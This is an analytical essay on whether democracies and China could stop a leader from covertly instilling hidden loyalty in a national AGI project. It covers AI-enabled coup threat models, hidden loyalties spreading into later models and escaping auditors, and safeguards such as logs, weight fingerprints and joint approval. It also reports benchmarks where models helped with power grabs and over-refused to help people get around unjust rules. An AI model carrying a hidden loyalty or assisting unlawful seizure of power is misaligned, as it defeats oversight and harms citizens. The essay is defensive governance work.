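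Orbán could still lose an election, and he did on 12 April 2026, when the Tisza party, led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won 141 of 199 seats. Orbán conceded that night. Magyar then began amending the constitution with his own two-thirds majority. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past terms, which in practice bars Orbán from returning, as *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW, explains. On 13 July it passed a much broader amendment by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz boycotting. The amendment ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, set a retirement age of 70 that removed the Constitutional Court's president, Péter Polt, and barred members of parliament from serving more than twelve years.

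In *Hungary* (2026), Human Rights Watch agreed that the new government had a mandate to repair the damage but objected to the method. The public had five days to comment, and the government could have tried to impeach Sulyok under the existing rules. But the Constitutional Court, whose president was a long-time ally of Orbán, would have judged the case. In *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?*, Hanson (2026) reported in September that many Hungarians supported Magyar's changes, although analysts warned of a backlash.

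The government is now preparing another constitution. *Így készül az új alkotmány* (Gábor 2026) describes a proposed drafting body of forty members that would include the opposition, universities and civic groups. It would have no power to decide, and the government would write the final text. Magyar is consulting more widely than Orbán did, but like Orbán he will not need his opponents' votes to adopt the constitution.

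Hungary's constitution was unusually easy to capture because one election to one chamber could provide all the votes.

| Country | Votes needed to amend the constitution | Could one party get them at one election? |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Two thirds of a single chamber | Yes, as in 2010 and 2026 |
| France | A majority in each chamber, then a referendum or three fifths of both chambers together | Only with support in the Senate, which local officials elect |
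| Germany | Two thirds of the Bundestag and two thirds of the Bundesrat | Very unlikely, since Länder governments cast the Bundesrat's votes |

Germany also forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, the rule of law or the division into Länder. A French president may be able to amend the constitution without Parliament's consent, because de Gaulle did so by referendum in 1962 and the Constitutional Council refused to review the result.

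### The test order in France

The project's director would probably treat the order as normal. French presidents have had sole command of the country's nuclear weapons for sixty years, and the order would seem to extend that command to its most powerful software. The constitution requires the prime minister to countersign most presidential acts, including those on defence, so a director who asked for the prime minister's signature would be legally right to do so. But a prime minister who owes the job to the president would probably sign.

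That would change if the president's opponents controlled the Assembly and one of them was prime minister. France has had three such periods, totalling about nine years. The constitution makes the prime minister responsible for national defence and puts the civil service and the armed forces at the government's disposal. A prime minister opposed to the president could therefore ask what the director was doing and tell officials not to install the models.

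An engineer who wanted to raise a warning would have few places to take it. Parliamentary committees of inquiry have no right to defence secrets, and judges cannot read classified papers until a minister declassifies them. If the order became public, the Conseil d'État could use its urgent procedure for protecting basic freedoms, which calls for a ruling within 48 hours. The judges would have to decide whether control of the government's own AI was a matter of foreign relations or defence strategy. They would probably decide that it was not for civilian ministries, but might decline to review the army's models.

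France would very probably not stop the test order if it stayed secret. If the order came out within the first two weeks, the chance of stopping it would be a little better than even. Ministers who refused to install the models, backed by the Conseil d'État and a majority of deputies, would be the most likely to stop it. Their biggest difficulty would be getting people to obey them, because the president would stay in office and the officers and engineers on strategic programmes are used to taking the president's word as final.

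### The test order in Germany

A chancellor's order would look strange from the start, because the director would work for a minister, quite possibly one from another party, and the chancellor would be asking him to deceive that minister. In peacetime, an order that let the chancellor's office overrule the defence minister's commands would also contradict the Basic Law. German officials must tell their superiors if they think an instruction is unlawful, and soldiers may refuse an order that serves no official purpose.

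Engineers in Germany have somewhat better protection than their counterparts elsewhere. Under the German criminal code, facts that violate the free democratic constitutional order are not state secrets. An engineer could also confide in a member of the Bundestag, who may refuse to reveal the source even to a court. The engineer might still lose her job, and prosecutors could charge her under other secrecy laws. These risks would deter many people.

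If the news reached the coalition partner, its ministers could stop their departments from using the models and threaten to leave the government. Opposition members could ask the Constitutional Court for an emergency injunction and demand an inquiry at the same time. Germany's many veto players would not make the original order much harder to reverse, because it would be unlawful and opponents would need only a court ruling to undo it, not a new statute. The court would still have to appoint engineers to confirm that the loyalty had been removed from the models.

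War would weaken these checks. After a formal finding that Germany is under attack, the chancellor commands the armed forces, and a 48-member committee can take over the work of both chambers if the Bundestag cannot meet. An attack or a convincing threat of one is also a likely reason for Germany to start an AGI project in a hurry.

In peacetime, Germany would have close to a 50% chance of stopping the test order even if the chancellor tried to keep it secret, because the director could hardly carry it out without deceiving his minister. If a coalition partner or the opposition learned of the order in the first two weeks, they would almost certainly stop it. Ministers from the coalition partner, supported by the Constitutional Court, would be the most likely to do so. Their biggest difficulty would be learning of the order in time, especially if the chancellor had put the project in the chancellery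 or given the ministry in charge to a close ally.

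## What the cross-country measures show

The verdicts on the five countries rest on their laws, their past conflicts and a good deal of judgement, so they need checking against scores that other people produced for other purposes. Two sets are especially useful. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project run from the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, relies on academics and other specialists. The *Rule of Law Index 2025* (2025), from the World Justice Project, an American non-profit, draws on both specialists and polls of the public. Both sets put Germany first among the five countries and China last, as the test order did, and differ from that order mainly on France.

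### How V-Dem scores a country

V-Dem's index of legislative constraints combines four questions. Experts judge whether the legislature questions officials in practice, whether it would investigate them, whether other watchdogs such as auditors and prosecutors would do so, and whether opposition parties can exercise oversight. The question about legislative investigations comes closest to the test order. For it, experts judge how likely a legislative body would be to investigate and reach an unfavourable conclusion if the executive were doing something unconstitutional, illegal or unethical. Answers run from 0 (extremely unlikely) to 4 (certain or nearly certain).

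The five questions in the index of judicial constraints cover whether the executive respects the constitution, whether the government obeys the highest court and other courts, and whether judges at each level decide independently.

V-Dem typically has five or more experts answer each question about a country, describing the situation on 31 December. Some experts are stricter than others, so one expert's "likely" may be another's "as likely as not". To correct for this, V-Dem has some experts rate several countries and asks many to rate the same hypothetical countries. A statistical model then estimates how strict and reliable each expert is.

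V-Dem's model produces a best estimate and a range around it, usually reported as a 68 percent range. If the model is right, the true value has about a two in three chance of falling within that range. The range widens when experts disagree, but it does not account for mistakes they all share.

V-Dem averages the two constraint indices with a third, on civil liberties and equality before the law, to get its liberal component of democracy. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the United States 0.61 for legislative constraints, 0.84 for judicial constraints and 0.82 for civil liberties in 2025. These scores average about 0.76, close to the published figure of 0.75.

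### How the World Justice Project scores a country

The World Justice Project's factor called "constraints on government powers" has six parts:

- oversight by the legislature
- oversight by the courts
- independent auditing and review
- punishment of official misconduct
- freedom of the press, parties and citizens to criticise the government
- lawful transfers of power

The organisation polls the public in each country every few years and sends questionnaires to lawyers and academics every year. The 2025 edition drew on more than 215,000 members of the public and 4,100 expert responses from 143 countries and territories, an average of about 29 expert responses for each.

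Staff turn the answers into numbers between 0 and 1 and take simple averages, first within each factor and then across all eight. Legislative oversight is one of six equally weighted parts of one factor, so it makes up one forty-eighth of a country's overall score. If a legislature's score fell from 0.6 to zero and nothing else changed, the overall score would fall by just over 0.01. Statisticians at the European Commission periodically test how sensitive the results are to these scoring choices, but the scores are published without a margin of error.

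### The scores

| Country | V-Dem liberal component, 2025 | World Justice Project overall score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.83 |
| France | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.72 |
| South Korea | 0.91 ± 0.03 | 0.74 |
| United Kingdom | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Japan | 0.90 ± 0.04 | 0.78 |
| United States | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.68 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.26 ± 0.06 | 0.64 |
| China | 0.14 ± 0.04 | 0.48 |

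The figures after the ± sign are standard deviations, which correspond roughly to the 68 percent range.

The United Arab Emirates scores close to the United States in the last column, although it has no elected parliament that could stop its rulers. The overall score also counts crime, corruption and the enforcement of regulations. A state can do well on all of these without restraining its leader, so V-Dem's column is a better guide to domestic checks.

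If news of the test order got out within two weeks, Germany would be the most likely to stop it, followed by the United Kingdom, the United States, France and China. V-Dem's scores rank eight of the ten possible pairs of countries the same way. This supports the ranking less than the count suggests, because seven of those eight pairs include Germany or China, the two easiest countries to place. The other two pairs both involve France, which V-Dem puts second.

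Nord and colleagues also list the United Kingdom among ten countries that have recently begun moving towards autocracy. They identify these countries using V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which covers elections and freedom of expression. Britain's score on the liberal component has not fallen significantly in ten years.

### How the American and Chinese scores have changed

V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index combines the liberal component with the Electoral Democracy Index. On this broader measure, the United States fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during Trump's first term, recovered to 0.79 by 2023, and dropped to 0.57 in 2025. Pew Research Center (2026) compared three organisations' evaluations, including V-Dem's, and found that all showed American democracy weakening over the past decade, with notable declines in 2025. The United States' overall World Justice Project score fell from 0.73 in 2015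 to 0.68 in 2025. Business Law Today's *Rule of Law Recession Accelerates as Authoritarian Trend Deepens, WJP Index Finds* attributes the latest fall mainly to weaker constraints on government and weaker fundamental rights.

Weaker constraints from Congress account for the largest part of the change in V-Dem's US data. The score for legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year, its lowest level in more than a century, while the score for judicial constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84. Nord and colleagues point out that Congress let the president cancel or redirect spending it had approved, and that it passed only 49 laws in 2025, while he signed 225 executive orders.

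They conclude that Congress is now unlikely to investigate wrongdoing by the executive, which slightly overstates their own results. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means "as likely as not", the score for investigations by Congress fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025. The score for other watchdogs fell further, from 3.2 to 1.4, which is below the midpoint. This second fall may matter more for the test order, because inspectors general are among the few people an engineer could lawfully report the order to.

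Republican control of Congress explains some of the decline, but probably not all of it. Williams shows in *American Backsliding?* that the American score for legislative constraints stayed well above the world average from 1950 to 2024, even though one party often held the White House and both chambers during that time. By 2025 the score was barely above average. The data stop at the end of that year, so they cover neither the votes on the Iran war nor the Democratic victory in November 2026. The score could recover once Democrats chair the committees.

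China's scores have hardly changed. The World Justice Project gave it 0.48 overall in both 2015 and 2025. It scored 0.04 on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index in 2025, and V-Dem finds no significant change over ten years. Yet Xi became much harder to restrain in that decade. The indices don't capture this because they measure checks by legislatures, courts and independent watchdogs, while the people who might have restrained a Chinese leader were senior members of his own party.

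### Whether experts exaggerate the decline

Experts who keep reading that democracy is in trouble may mark their own country down without noticing. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng tested whether the worldwide decline in expert scores also appears in measures that require less judgement. One was how well governments did in elections, since a leader who is dismantling democracy should become harder to defeat. They also counted lethal attacks on journalists and, as *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* notes, considered constraints on executives. They found little evidence of a global decline over the past decade, and suggested that experts may have become too gloomy or that leaders may have turned to subtler methods that these measures miss.

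The second explanation fits the United States in 2025 rather well, because a count of election results or murdered journalists would not show that Congress had given up control of spending. In *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, Freedom House, an American organisation with its own expert ratings, similarly attributes the disagreement to the narrower range of facts that Little and Meng used.

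V-Dem's researchers replied that they had tested whether their experts were growing more pessimistic, partly by comparing successive editions of the data to see whether the experts kept revising their scores downwards, and had found no evidence of it. They also argued that supposedly objective counts contain hidden judgements, such as whether a journalist's murder was connected to her work.

Independent evidence on bias among American experts is mildly reassuring. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* found that people who had coded for V-Dem were no more pessimistic about American democracy than other experts in the same surveys, and neither were those who were vocal about it on Twitter. But comparing experts with one another would not expose a bias they all share. Many of V-Dem's experts are academics, and the Trump administration has used federal funding to pressure universities, so some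 of its American experts have a personal reason to dislike the administration.

Little and Meng seem to be at least partly right about the world as a whole. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, which uses observable facts to predict expert scores, found that the average level of democracy had stayed the same or declined modestly. In a commentary printed in the *Democracy Report*, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators defend the data but call some of the report's conclusions overstated. They note that 175 of 179 countries did not change significantly on the Liberal Democracy Index between 2024 and 2025. They also describe the American drop as the year's "big story".

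The dispute has little effect on comparisons between the five countries. In their reply to critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng say they do not claim that experts have misjudged any particular country. Even if experts' pessimism caused half of the fall in the American score for legislative constraints, the corrected score would be about 0.73, and the liberal component would rise from 0.75 to about 0.79. The United States would still be well below the United Kingdom and far above China.

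### Why a secret programme is different

A more serious problem is that both indices measure government as a whole. An expert judging whether a legislature would investigate wrongdoing probably thinks of the cases she knows about, such as spending scandals and bad appointments. The World Justice Project's experts work in civil and commercial law, criminal justice, labour law and public health. A labour lawyer, for example, may know whether ministries obey tribunals but is unlikely to know whether anyone inspects a classified laboratory.

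An average can hide one very weak area. A country whose checks rated 0.95 in 99 areas of government and 0.20 in one other would still average 0.94, which is France's V-Dem score. France probably has such a weak area in its nuclear force, which the president controls almost alone. An AGI project would probably resemble the nuclear force more than a pension reform, so the lower verdict on France is more plausible than its V-Dem score suggests.

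Neither index measures how well a country's checks work against a secret order. Any score for South Korea in 2024, for example, would apply equally to Yoon's secret drone flight, which went ahead, and to his televised declaration of martial law, which failed within hours. The indices' questions about constraints on the executive also leave out the engineers on an AGI project, who would be among the first to know about such an order.

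### From a score to a probability

The United States scores 0.75 on the liberal component and China scores 0.14, a gap of 0.61. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard deviation of the gap is the square root of 0.06² + 0.04², or about 0.07. The gap is more than eight times as large, so the kind of error V-Dem measures could not plausibly reverse the order. For France and the United Kingdom, the gap is 0.04 and its standard deviation is also about 0.04, so the two countries are too close to rank with confidence.

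The scores are based on expert opinions and placed on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody has been able to compare them with how often leaders capture AGI projects, because no such project has existed. A score of 0.75 therefore does not mean there is a 75 percent chance that the United States would stop the test order, and the scores do not show that American checks are five times as strong as Chinese ones.

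To get a probability, one has to add an assumption about how scores translate into outcomes. Here are two invented ones:

| Assumption | Chance of capture in the United States | Chance of capture in China |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone learns of the order, and the score is the chance of stopping it | 25% | 86% |
| The order leaks in one case out of five, and the score is the chance of stopping it after a leak | 85% | 97% |

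The United States comes out ahead under both assumptions, which are applied to the same scores. Under the first, an American victory in the race to AGI would be safer than a Chinese one by 61 percentage points. Under the second, the difference is only 12 points, and capture is likely in either country. Choosing between the assumptions requires knowing how likely the order is to leak, which neither index measures.

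## What happens to checks when AI replaces officials and soldiers

The verdicts on the five countries depend on people who might refuse to help the leader, such as an engineer who talks to a committee or a minister who resigns. If the AGI project succeeds, the state will need fewer of these people every year. A leader who failed to capture the project while it was being built could therefore have a better chance later, and the gap in domestic checks between Germany and China, or countries like them, could shrink.

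Governments have only begun to hand work over to AI. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* reported 3,611 AI uses in the US executive branch in April 2026, about half of them in operation or on trial. In May, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) wrote in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that AI had not yet transformed how the executive branch works, but they expect it to reach the federal workforce eventually.

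### How AI could help a leader take over

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help. AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking could remove that need, and the paper identifies three ways a leader could exploit this.

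AI workers might be openly loyal to whoever runs an institution. For example, an army expecting a war might buy robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone deciding which comes first. The robots may then carry out some illegal orders. This could happen without a plot, because heads of state normally expect the army to obey them.

AI might also have a hidden loyalty, as in the test order. A leader whose AI did the engineers' work would no longer have to worry that an engineer might reveal the loyalty. A model with a hidden loyalty could also build it into later models, some of which the army might use years afterwards. Auditors might not find it if the project's AI was much more capable than theirs.

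Finally, a few people might keep the strongest models for themselves. A president with exclusive access would have better legal advice, propaganda and hacking than any opponent, even if people still staffed the ministries and the army. He could also ask the models how to get the army to accept robots that answered to him.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson observes that mature democracies have resisted military coups well but have been less good at resisting elected leaders who remove checks one at a time, as in Venezuela. He thinks AI makes this gradual route more plausible because the leader no longer needs a broad coalition of helpers.

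### What each check needs

A check can fail because people stop cooperating with it, because events move too fast, or because nobody outside the leader's circle knows what is going on.

| Check | People's cooperation | Time | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Officials have to carry out its laws | Days to months | Usually needs an insider |
| Courts | Officials have to obey rulings | Hours to years | Needs evidence of harm |
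| Party elite | Guards and soldiers have to take its side | Hours, once it agrees to act | Members need to know what the others think |
| Civil service | Its own refusal is the check | Little | Receives the orders itself |
| Army | Its own refusal is the check | Little | Receives the orders itself |
| Taxpayers | Their work and payments are the check | Months | Need to know enough to object |

Legislatures would suffer most from losing information. The My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib became public because people inside the armed forces spoke up. O'Keefe and colleagues expect government AI to keep secrets by default, so officials could give it their most controversial work. AI's speed adds to the problem. In September, critics told a hearing in Washington that AI targeting might outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster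 than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Courts need time to forbid an act before it happens. If thousands of AI agents carry out an order within minutes, victims can only seek compensation, and American law makes it hard to win damages from the federal government. Victims may not even know whom to sue, because an AI agent acting online need not reveal that it works for the government.

A party elite can restrain a leader who needs its members to run the country, and in China this is the only domestic check of any strength. In the earlier example, an ally's position was worth 100 to him, and would still be worth 40 if the leader took full control. If AI could do his job, the 40 might fall to almost nothing. He would then have reason to rebel even at poor odds, but the odds would get worse as machines replaced the guards whose help he needed. The elite's best chance to act is therefore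 before the leader has working replacements.

Civil servants can obstruct a leader simply because there are so many of them. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that the main limit on American presidents has always been practical. A president cannot supervise nearly three million employees, or hold an opinion on more than about thirty issues. A model trained on a president's speeches and orders could apply his preferences to every decision, including ones as minor as a permit to build on a wetland.

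Officials also lack the staff to enforce every law, so they have to choose which ones to enforce. AI sharply reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), so a leader could have every opponent's taxes and permits examined. Some of this friction is not worth keeping, because it delays lawful policies that people voted for, and Rozenshtein himself expects AI to make public services faster and less biased. But the friction is also one of the few remaining limits on Xi Jinping, and loyal AI would remove it.

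Soldiers mostly obey, but they can question an order, stall, or refuse one that is plainly illegal, as some South Korean commanders did in 2024. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes how automation removes this option from the bottom of the hierarchy upwards. The US Air Force is developing drones that fly alongside a crewed aircraft and take orders from it, replacing human pilots who could have refused. If machines then take over directing the drones, and later each level of command above them, one person at the top could eventually command the whole force.

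A coup could succeed with only part of the military. Forethought notes that some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the other units did not intervene. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that a leader might need only 10 percent of the army's machines, provided the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

Rasmussen and Kwan (2026) argue in *Who Checks the President?* that elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public should check contentious policies, rather than soldiers. That is right for most policies, since generals who overrule an elected president are also dangerous. But soldiers' ability to refuse orders still matters if they are told to arrest the legislature, because the elected officials then need protection themselves. Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that seizing power by force is much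 harder than many people in AI safety suggest. His argument is about AI that escapes human control, and it applies less to a head of state, who already has lawful command of the army.

Taxpayers have leverage because most governments depend on what their citizens earn. Governments funded by oil are often less accountable, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Forethought expects something similar if a state can fund itself by taxing AI projects. A general strike would not threaten a government whose revenue came from data centres and whose machines could do the strikers' jobs. Norway is an exception to the resource curse, since it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. But Norway still needed its citizens to work, and a state with AGI might not.

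### Would winning the race end American democracy?

If every check weakens, democracies have more to lose than China does. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman take this furthest. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, address people who want the United States to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental work, before China does. They agree that American dominance would be preferable to Chinese dominance if the United States stayed a liberal democracy, but they think winning would probably stop it from being one. Their argument has four steps:

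1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage over all others.
2. The few people who controlled it would have a similar advantage over everyone else in their own country.
3. Democracy would then survive only if those people were well-meaning and competent.
4. A race makes this worse because the project has to move quickly and secretly, without the public's involvement.

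Katzke and Futerman borrow the first step from advocates of a race, without defending it, to show that the advocates' own assumptions count against them. They doubt that AGI alone would have the same effect, because it might spread gradually through many economies while rival armies kept up. But a leader could become dangerous at home well before AI was powerful enough to defeat a foreign rival. To defeat China, the United States would have to overcome nuclear weapons, whereas a president who wanted to rule alone would have to overcome judges, legislators and police officers.

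The second step is the weakest, because it assumes that a state's advantage belongs to whoever runs the AI system. American presidents have had sole authority over nuclear weapons that could destroy any country, and none has used them to rule at home, so the state's advantage does not automatically pass to the person who controls it. The comparison is limited, because nuclear weapons are useless for arresting a senator or rigging an election, and AI would be good at both. Much depends on how many people have to agree before anyone can use the system. If its most important uses required consent from the president, a congressional committee and a judge, none of them would have the advantage alone. Katzke and Futerman accept that a superintelligence would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, but they doubt that anything could reliably limit so much power.

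The third step follows if the second is true. The fourth is only partly right about secrecy. Elsewhere in the paper, Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could hardly hide such a project from China, which could watch the project's energy use, supply chains and researchers. If so, it could hardly hide the project from Congress either. The test order is much easier to hide, because it changes what the models do inside a project everyone knows about.

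Their argument about haste is more convincing. With China only months behind, a government that wanted to win would be reluctant to accept any safeguard that delayed the project by a month. But a rule that Congress passes before the race becomes close would cause no delay later.

The argument therefore describes well what would happen to a winner that had not prepared. It does not show that American and Chinese victories would be equally dangerous, because the United States still has people outside the president's control who could insist on preparing.

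### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares two kinds of government AI. An "AI henchman" is loyal to its user and will break the law when that helps. A law-following AI is also loyal, but refuses to break a core set of laws that includes the constitution and the criminal code. In the paper's example, a president orders commandos to kill a political rival. Human commandos have a duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed, but the threat of prison can't deter an AI.

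*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) proposes that the law give AI agents legal duties without legal rights. It explains that this extends an old rule that people who act on someone else's behalf must still obey the law. Congress could refuse to fund an agency's AI until the agency had shown, in a specified test, that its models would refuse illegal orders.

Current models would not pass a strict test. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 models, half American and half Chinese, responded to requests for help with gaining power. When the user wanted to take power from somebody else, the models refused 23.6 percent of the time. They refused 13.8 percent of the time when the target was an individual and 41.3 percent when it was a whole society, so even in that case they usually gave some real help. These were chat requests that did not ask for anything plainly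 illegal, and the models had their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Models trained specifically to refuse illegal orders could do much better. *PowerBench* found no clear difference between American and Chinese models, so any lasting difference between the countries would have to come from their institutions.

Somebody also has to decide what the law is, and in the United States the president has a strong claim to do this for the executive branch. Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* describes the dismissal of three judge advocates general, who are senior military lawyers, as part of an effort to keep legal advice from obstructing Trump. An AI model that followed the White House's interpretation of the law would refuse very few of its requests.

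The law itself may be unjust or illegitimate. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models would help people get around rules that were unjust or absurd, had come from an illegitimate authority, or deserved an exception. The models refused 75.4 percent of the time, often after acknowledging what was wrong with the rule. A model that refused in this way would help to enforce whatever laws a leader managed to put in place.

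Law-following AI is only as protective as the law it follows. A German model could treat the unamendable parts of the Basic Law as fixed. A British model would have to change its behaviour whenever a parliamentary majority passed a new Act. A Chinese model would obey the Communist Party because the constitution establishes the Party's leadership.

A general duty to obey the law would not necessarily block the test order either, because no American statute plainly forbids it. Forethought recommends a separate rule that models must never help insert a hidden loyalty or bypass a project's security.

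### Logs, joint approval and rules made in advance

AI could also make a government easier to inspect. Models can write out their reasoning and record every action, and other models can read the records far faster than a human investigator could. Forethought proposes that US agencies log all their use of AI, keep the logs as federal records, and have software alert a congressional committee or a special court to suspicious behaviour. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could also answer subpoenas and comply with court orders automatically, which would make Congress less dependent on engineers willing to report abuses.

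Logs are only useful if the leader cannot edit or withhold them, so someone outside the executive has to hold a copy. A model with a hidden loyalty might also write misleading logs. Inspectors can get some protection from a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. If several bodies keep the original fingerprint, any of them can detect later tampering. The fingerprint cannot reveal a loyalty that was already in the model when the fingerprint was taken, so inspectors also need the training data and training code.

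Joint approval would limit what one person can order. Countries with nuclear weapons use three kinds of protection that Torges would adapt to military AI. The first ensures that the force acts only on genuine orders, and the second limits how much of the force a single compromised commander or system can reach. The third checks the order itself, by requiring a second person's consent or letting subordinates refuse it on narrow grounds such as illegality. Leaders readily accept the first two because these protect their own control. They often resist the third, which is the only one that would stop an illegal order from the top.

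Forethought suggests several ways to apply these ideas:

- No individual should command enough armed AI to stage a coup.
- Orders to large forces should pass through human officers or need several officials' consent.
- Several independent AI projects should supply the army, so that one hidden loyalty could not reach every machine.
- Armed machines should have an off-switch that does not rely on the AI's own judgement.

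*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends a board of technical experts inside the project, with legal authority from Congress to approve or forbid the training of new models. Technical staff could call an emergency pause, and anyone could raise concerns anonymously through a representative. The board would directly obstruct the test order if every retraining needed its approval. The president should not be able to dismiss its members, but the Supreme Court has become much more sympathetic to presidents who want to dismiss officials.

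Joint approval is too slow for missile defence, so lawmakers could leave fast defensive decisions to commanders. They could still require several signatures to change whom the government's AI models obey, because retraining the models takes weeks anyway and no emergency requires a president to make that change in secret.

All of this is easier to arrange before the project starts, because politicians who do not yet know who will control the models have reason to want limits on whoever does. US rules on autonomous weapons rest on a Pentagon directive that any administration could withdraw. Members of Congress have begun to draft laws on military AI, but *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) reported in July that important gaps remained. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged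 Congress to use the annual defence bill to set limits on military AI.

Rozenshtein doubts that statutes will be enough. A president can veto them, interpret them narrowly or classify the evidence, and an official who is supposed to approve each AI decision may do so without reviewing it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Safeguards that a determined president could eventually remove might still deter most presidents from trying to seize power.

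### Which states could run these safeguards

A safeguard needs someone who can hold the logs, inspect the models and refuse consent, and whom the leader cannot easily replace.

| Country | Bodies that could run the safeguards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The Constitutional Court, the federal audit office and a new body modelled on the Independent Control Council | The existing council supervises only the foreign intelligence service |
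| United States | Federal courts, congressional committees and the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress | The president can classify evidence and veto new rules |
| United Kingdom | The National Audit Office and the senior judges who approve surveillance warrants | A majority in Parliament can abolish any of them |
| France | The Conseil d'État and the commission that reviews domestic surveillance | Strategic weapons are outside their reach, and AGI might be too |
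| China | None | The auditors and investigators answer to the Party's leadership |

Britain already uses joint approval on a small scale. Under a 2016 law, most warrants to intercept communications need the consent of both a minister and a senior judge. Parliament could require the same for any change in who can give orders to a government model. The United States has the strongest independent bodies of any country likely to build AGI first, but it would need a new statute to give them a role inside the project, and Democrats will not be able to pass one alone.

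An invented example shows how risk after the project succeeds can narrow the difference between states. Suppose the chance that a leader has captured the project by the time it succeeds is 10 percent in one state and 90 percent in another, a gap of 80 points. If no one has captured it by then, the risk in both states is 5 percent a year. After twenty years, the chance of capture is 68 percent in the first state and 96 percent in the second, a gap of less than 30 points. If safeguards cut the first state's yearly risk to 1 percent, its chance of capture after twenty years is only 26 percent, and the gap is still 70 points.

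The differences between states would therefore probably last for some years after the project succeeded, but not indefinitely without intervention. Germany, the United States and the United Kingdom could preserve most of their advantage if, before AI took over most of the state's work, independent inspectors had a legal right to examine and block changes to the models. France could do the same only if its president gave up the kind of control over the project that he has over nuclear weapons. Without such safeguards, a democracy that won the race could become nearly as easy for one person to capture as China is now.

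## How the choice between a national and an international project depends on the winner

An international AGI project reduces the risk of capture only if its other members can stop a leader whom nobody at home can stop. That protection would matter most if the alternative were a project under China's leader, and less if it were a German project, because a German chancellor already faces coalition partners and a strong court. However, a joint project may move more slowly and let a rival finish first.

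### The case for a coalition

In January 2026, Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, published a detailed proposal for a joint project led by the United States, with eight other founding members. Four of them (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence with the United States, and the other four (Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) are essential to the chip supply chain. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to build AGI.

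Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) bases its model for an international project on Intelsat, an organisation of governments that built the first global network of communications satellites. It treats Intelsat as proof that a joint project led by the United States can build a strategically important technology. But nobody could have used Intelsat's satellites to replace an army, so its success is weak evidence about whether an AGI project would be captured.

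MacAskill gives two reasons why a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy. First, each member would fear domination by the others and so would demand safeguards. Second, few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to be one of them than a single leader picked at random.

*Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a forum version of Forethought's companion paper, gives a calculation in which any democratic leader has a 20 percent chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If four leaders would have to agree, and their wishes are independent, the chance that all four want this is 0.2 to the fourth power, or 0.16 percent.

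The argument about the median leader works well if every country has an equal vote. With nine leaders, the chance that at least five have authoritarian aims is about 2 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single leader. But MacAskill would give the United States 52 percent of the votes. The American president alone would then decide any question that a simple majority can settle, so the chance is 20 percent again.

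Leaders' aims are also correlated, because allied democracies go through the same wars, recessions and political movements. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of a shared crisis, which would raise each leader's chance of having authoritarian aims from 15 percent to 65 percent. Each leader's overall chance is still 20 percent, but the chance that four particular leaders all have such aims is 1.8 percent, compared with 0.16 percent if their aims were independent. That is eleven times as high, but still far below the risk from one leader. The American majority is therefore a bigger problem for MacAskill's argument than the links between countries.

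Forethought's choice of members for a joint project helps a little. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. Voters' opinions are indirect evidence about leaders, but they are a reason to keep control among established democracies.

It is less certain that members would protect Americans from their own president. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill argues that if several countries wrote the rules for an AI together, all of them would want to forbid it from helping an American president to seize unlawful power. They would have good reason to, because a dictator would be a more dangerous partner. But they might settle for a promise of security and a share of the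 profits, especially if the president threatened to leave and build AGI alone. EU members had far more leverage over Hungary than they would have over the United States, and they still failed to stop Viktor Orbán from filling the courts with loyalists.

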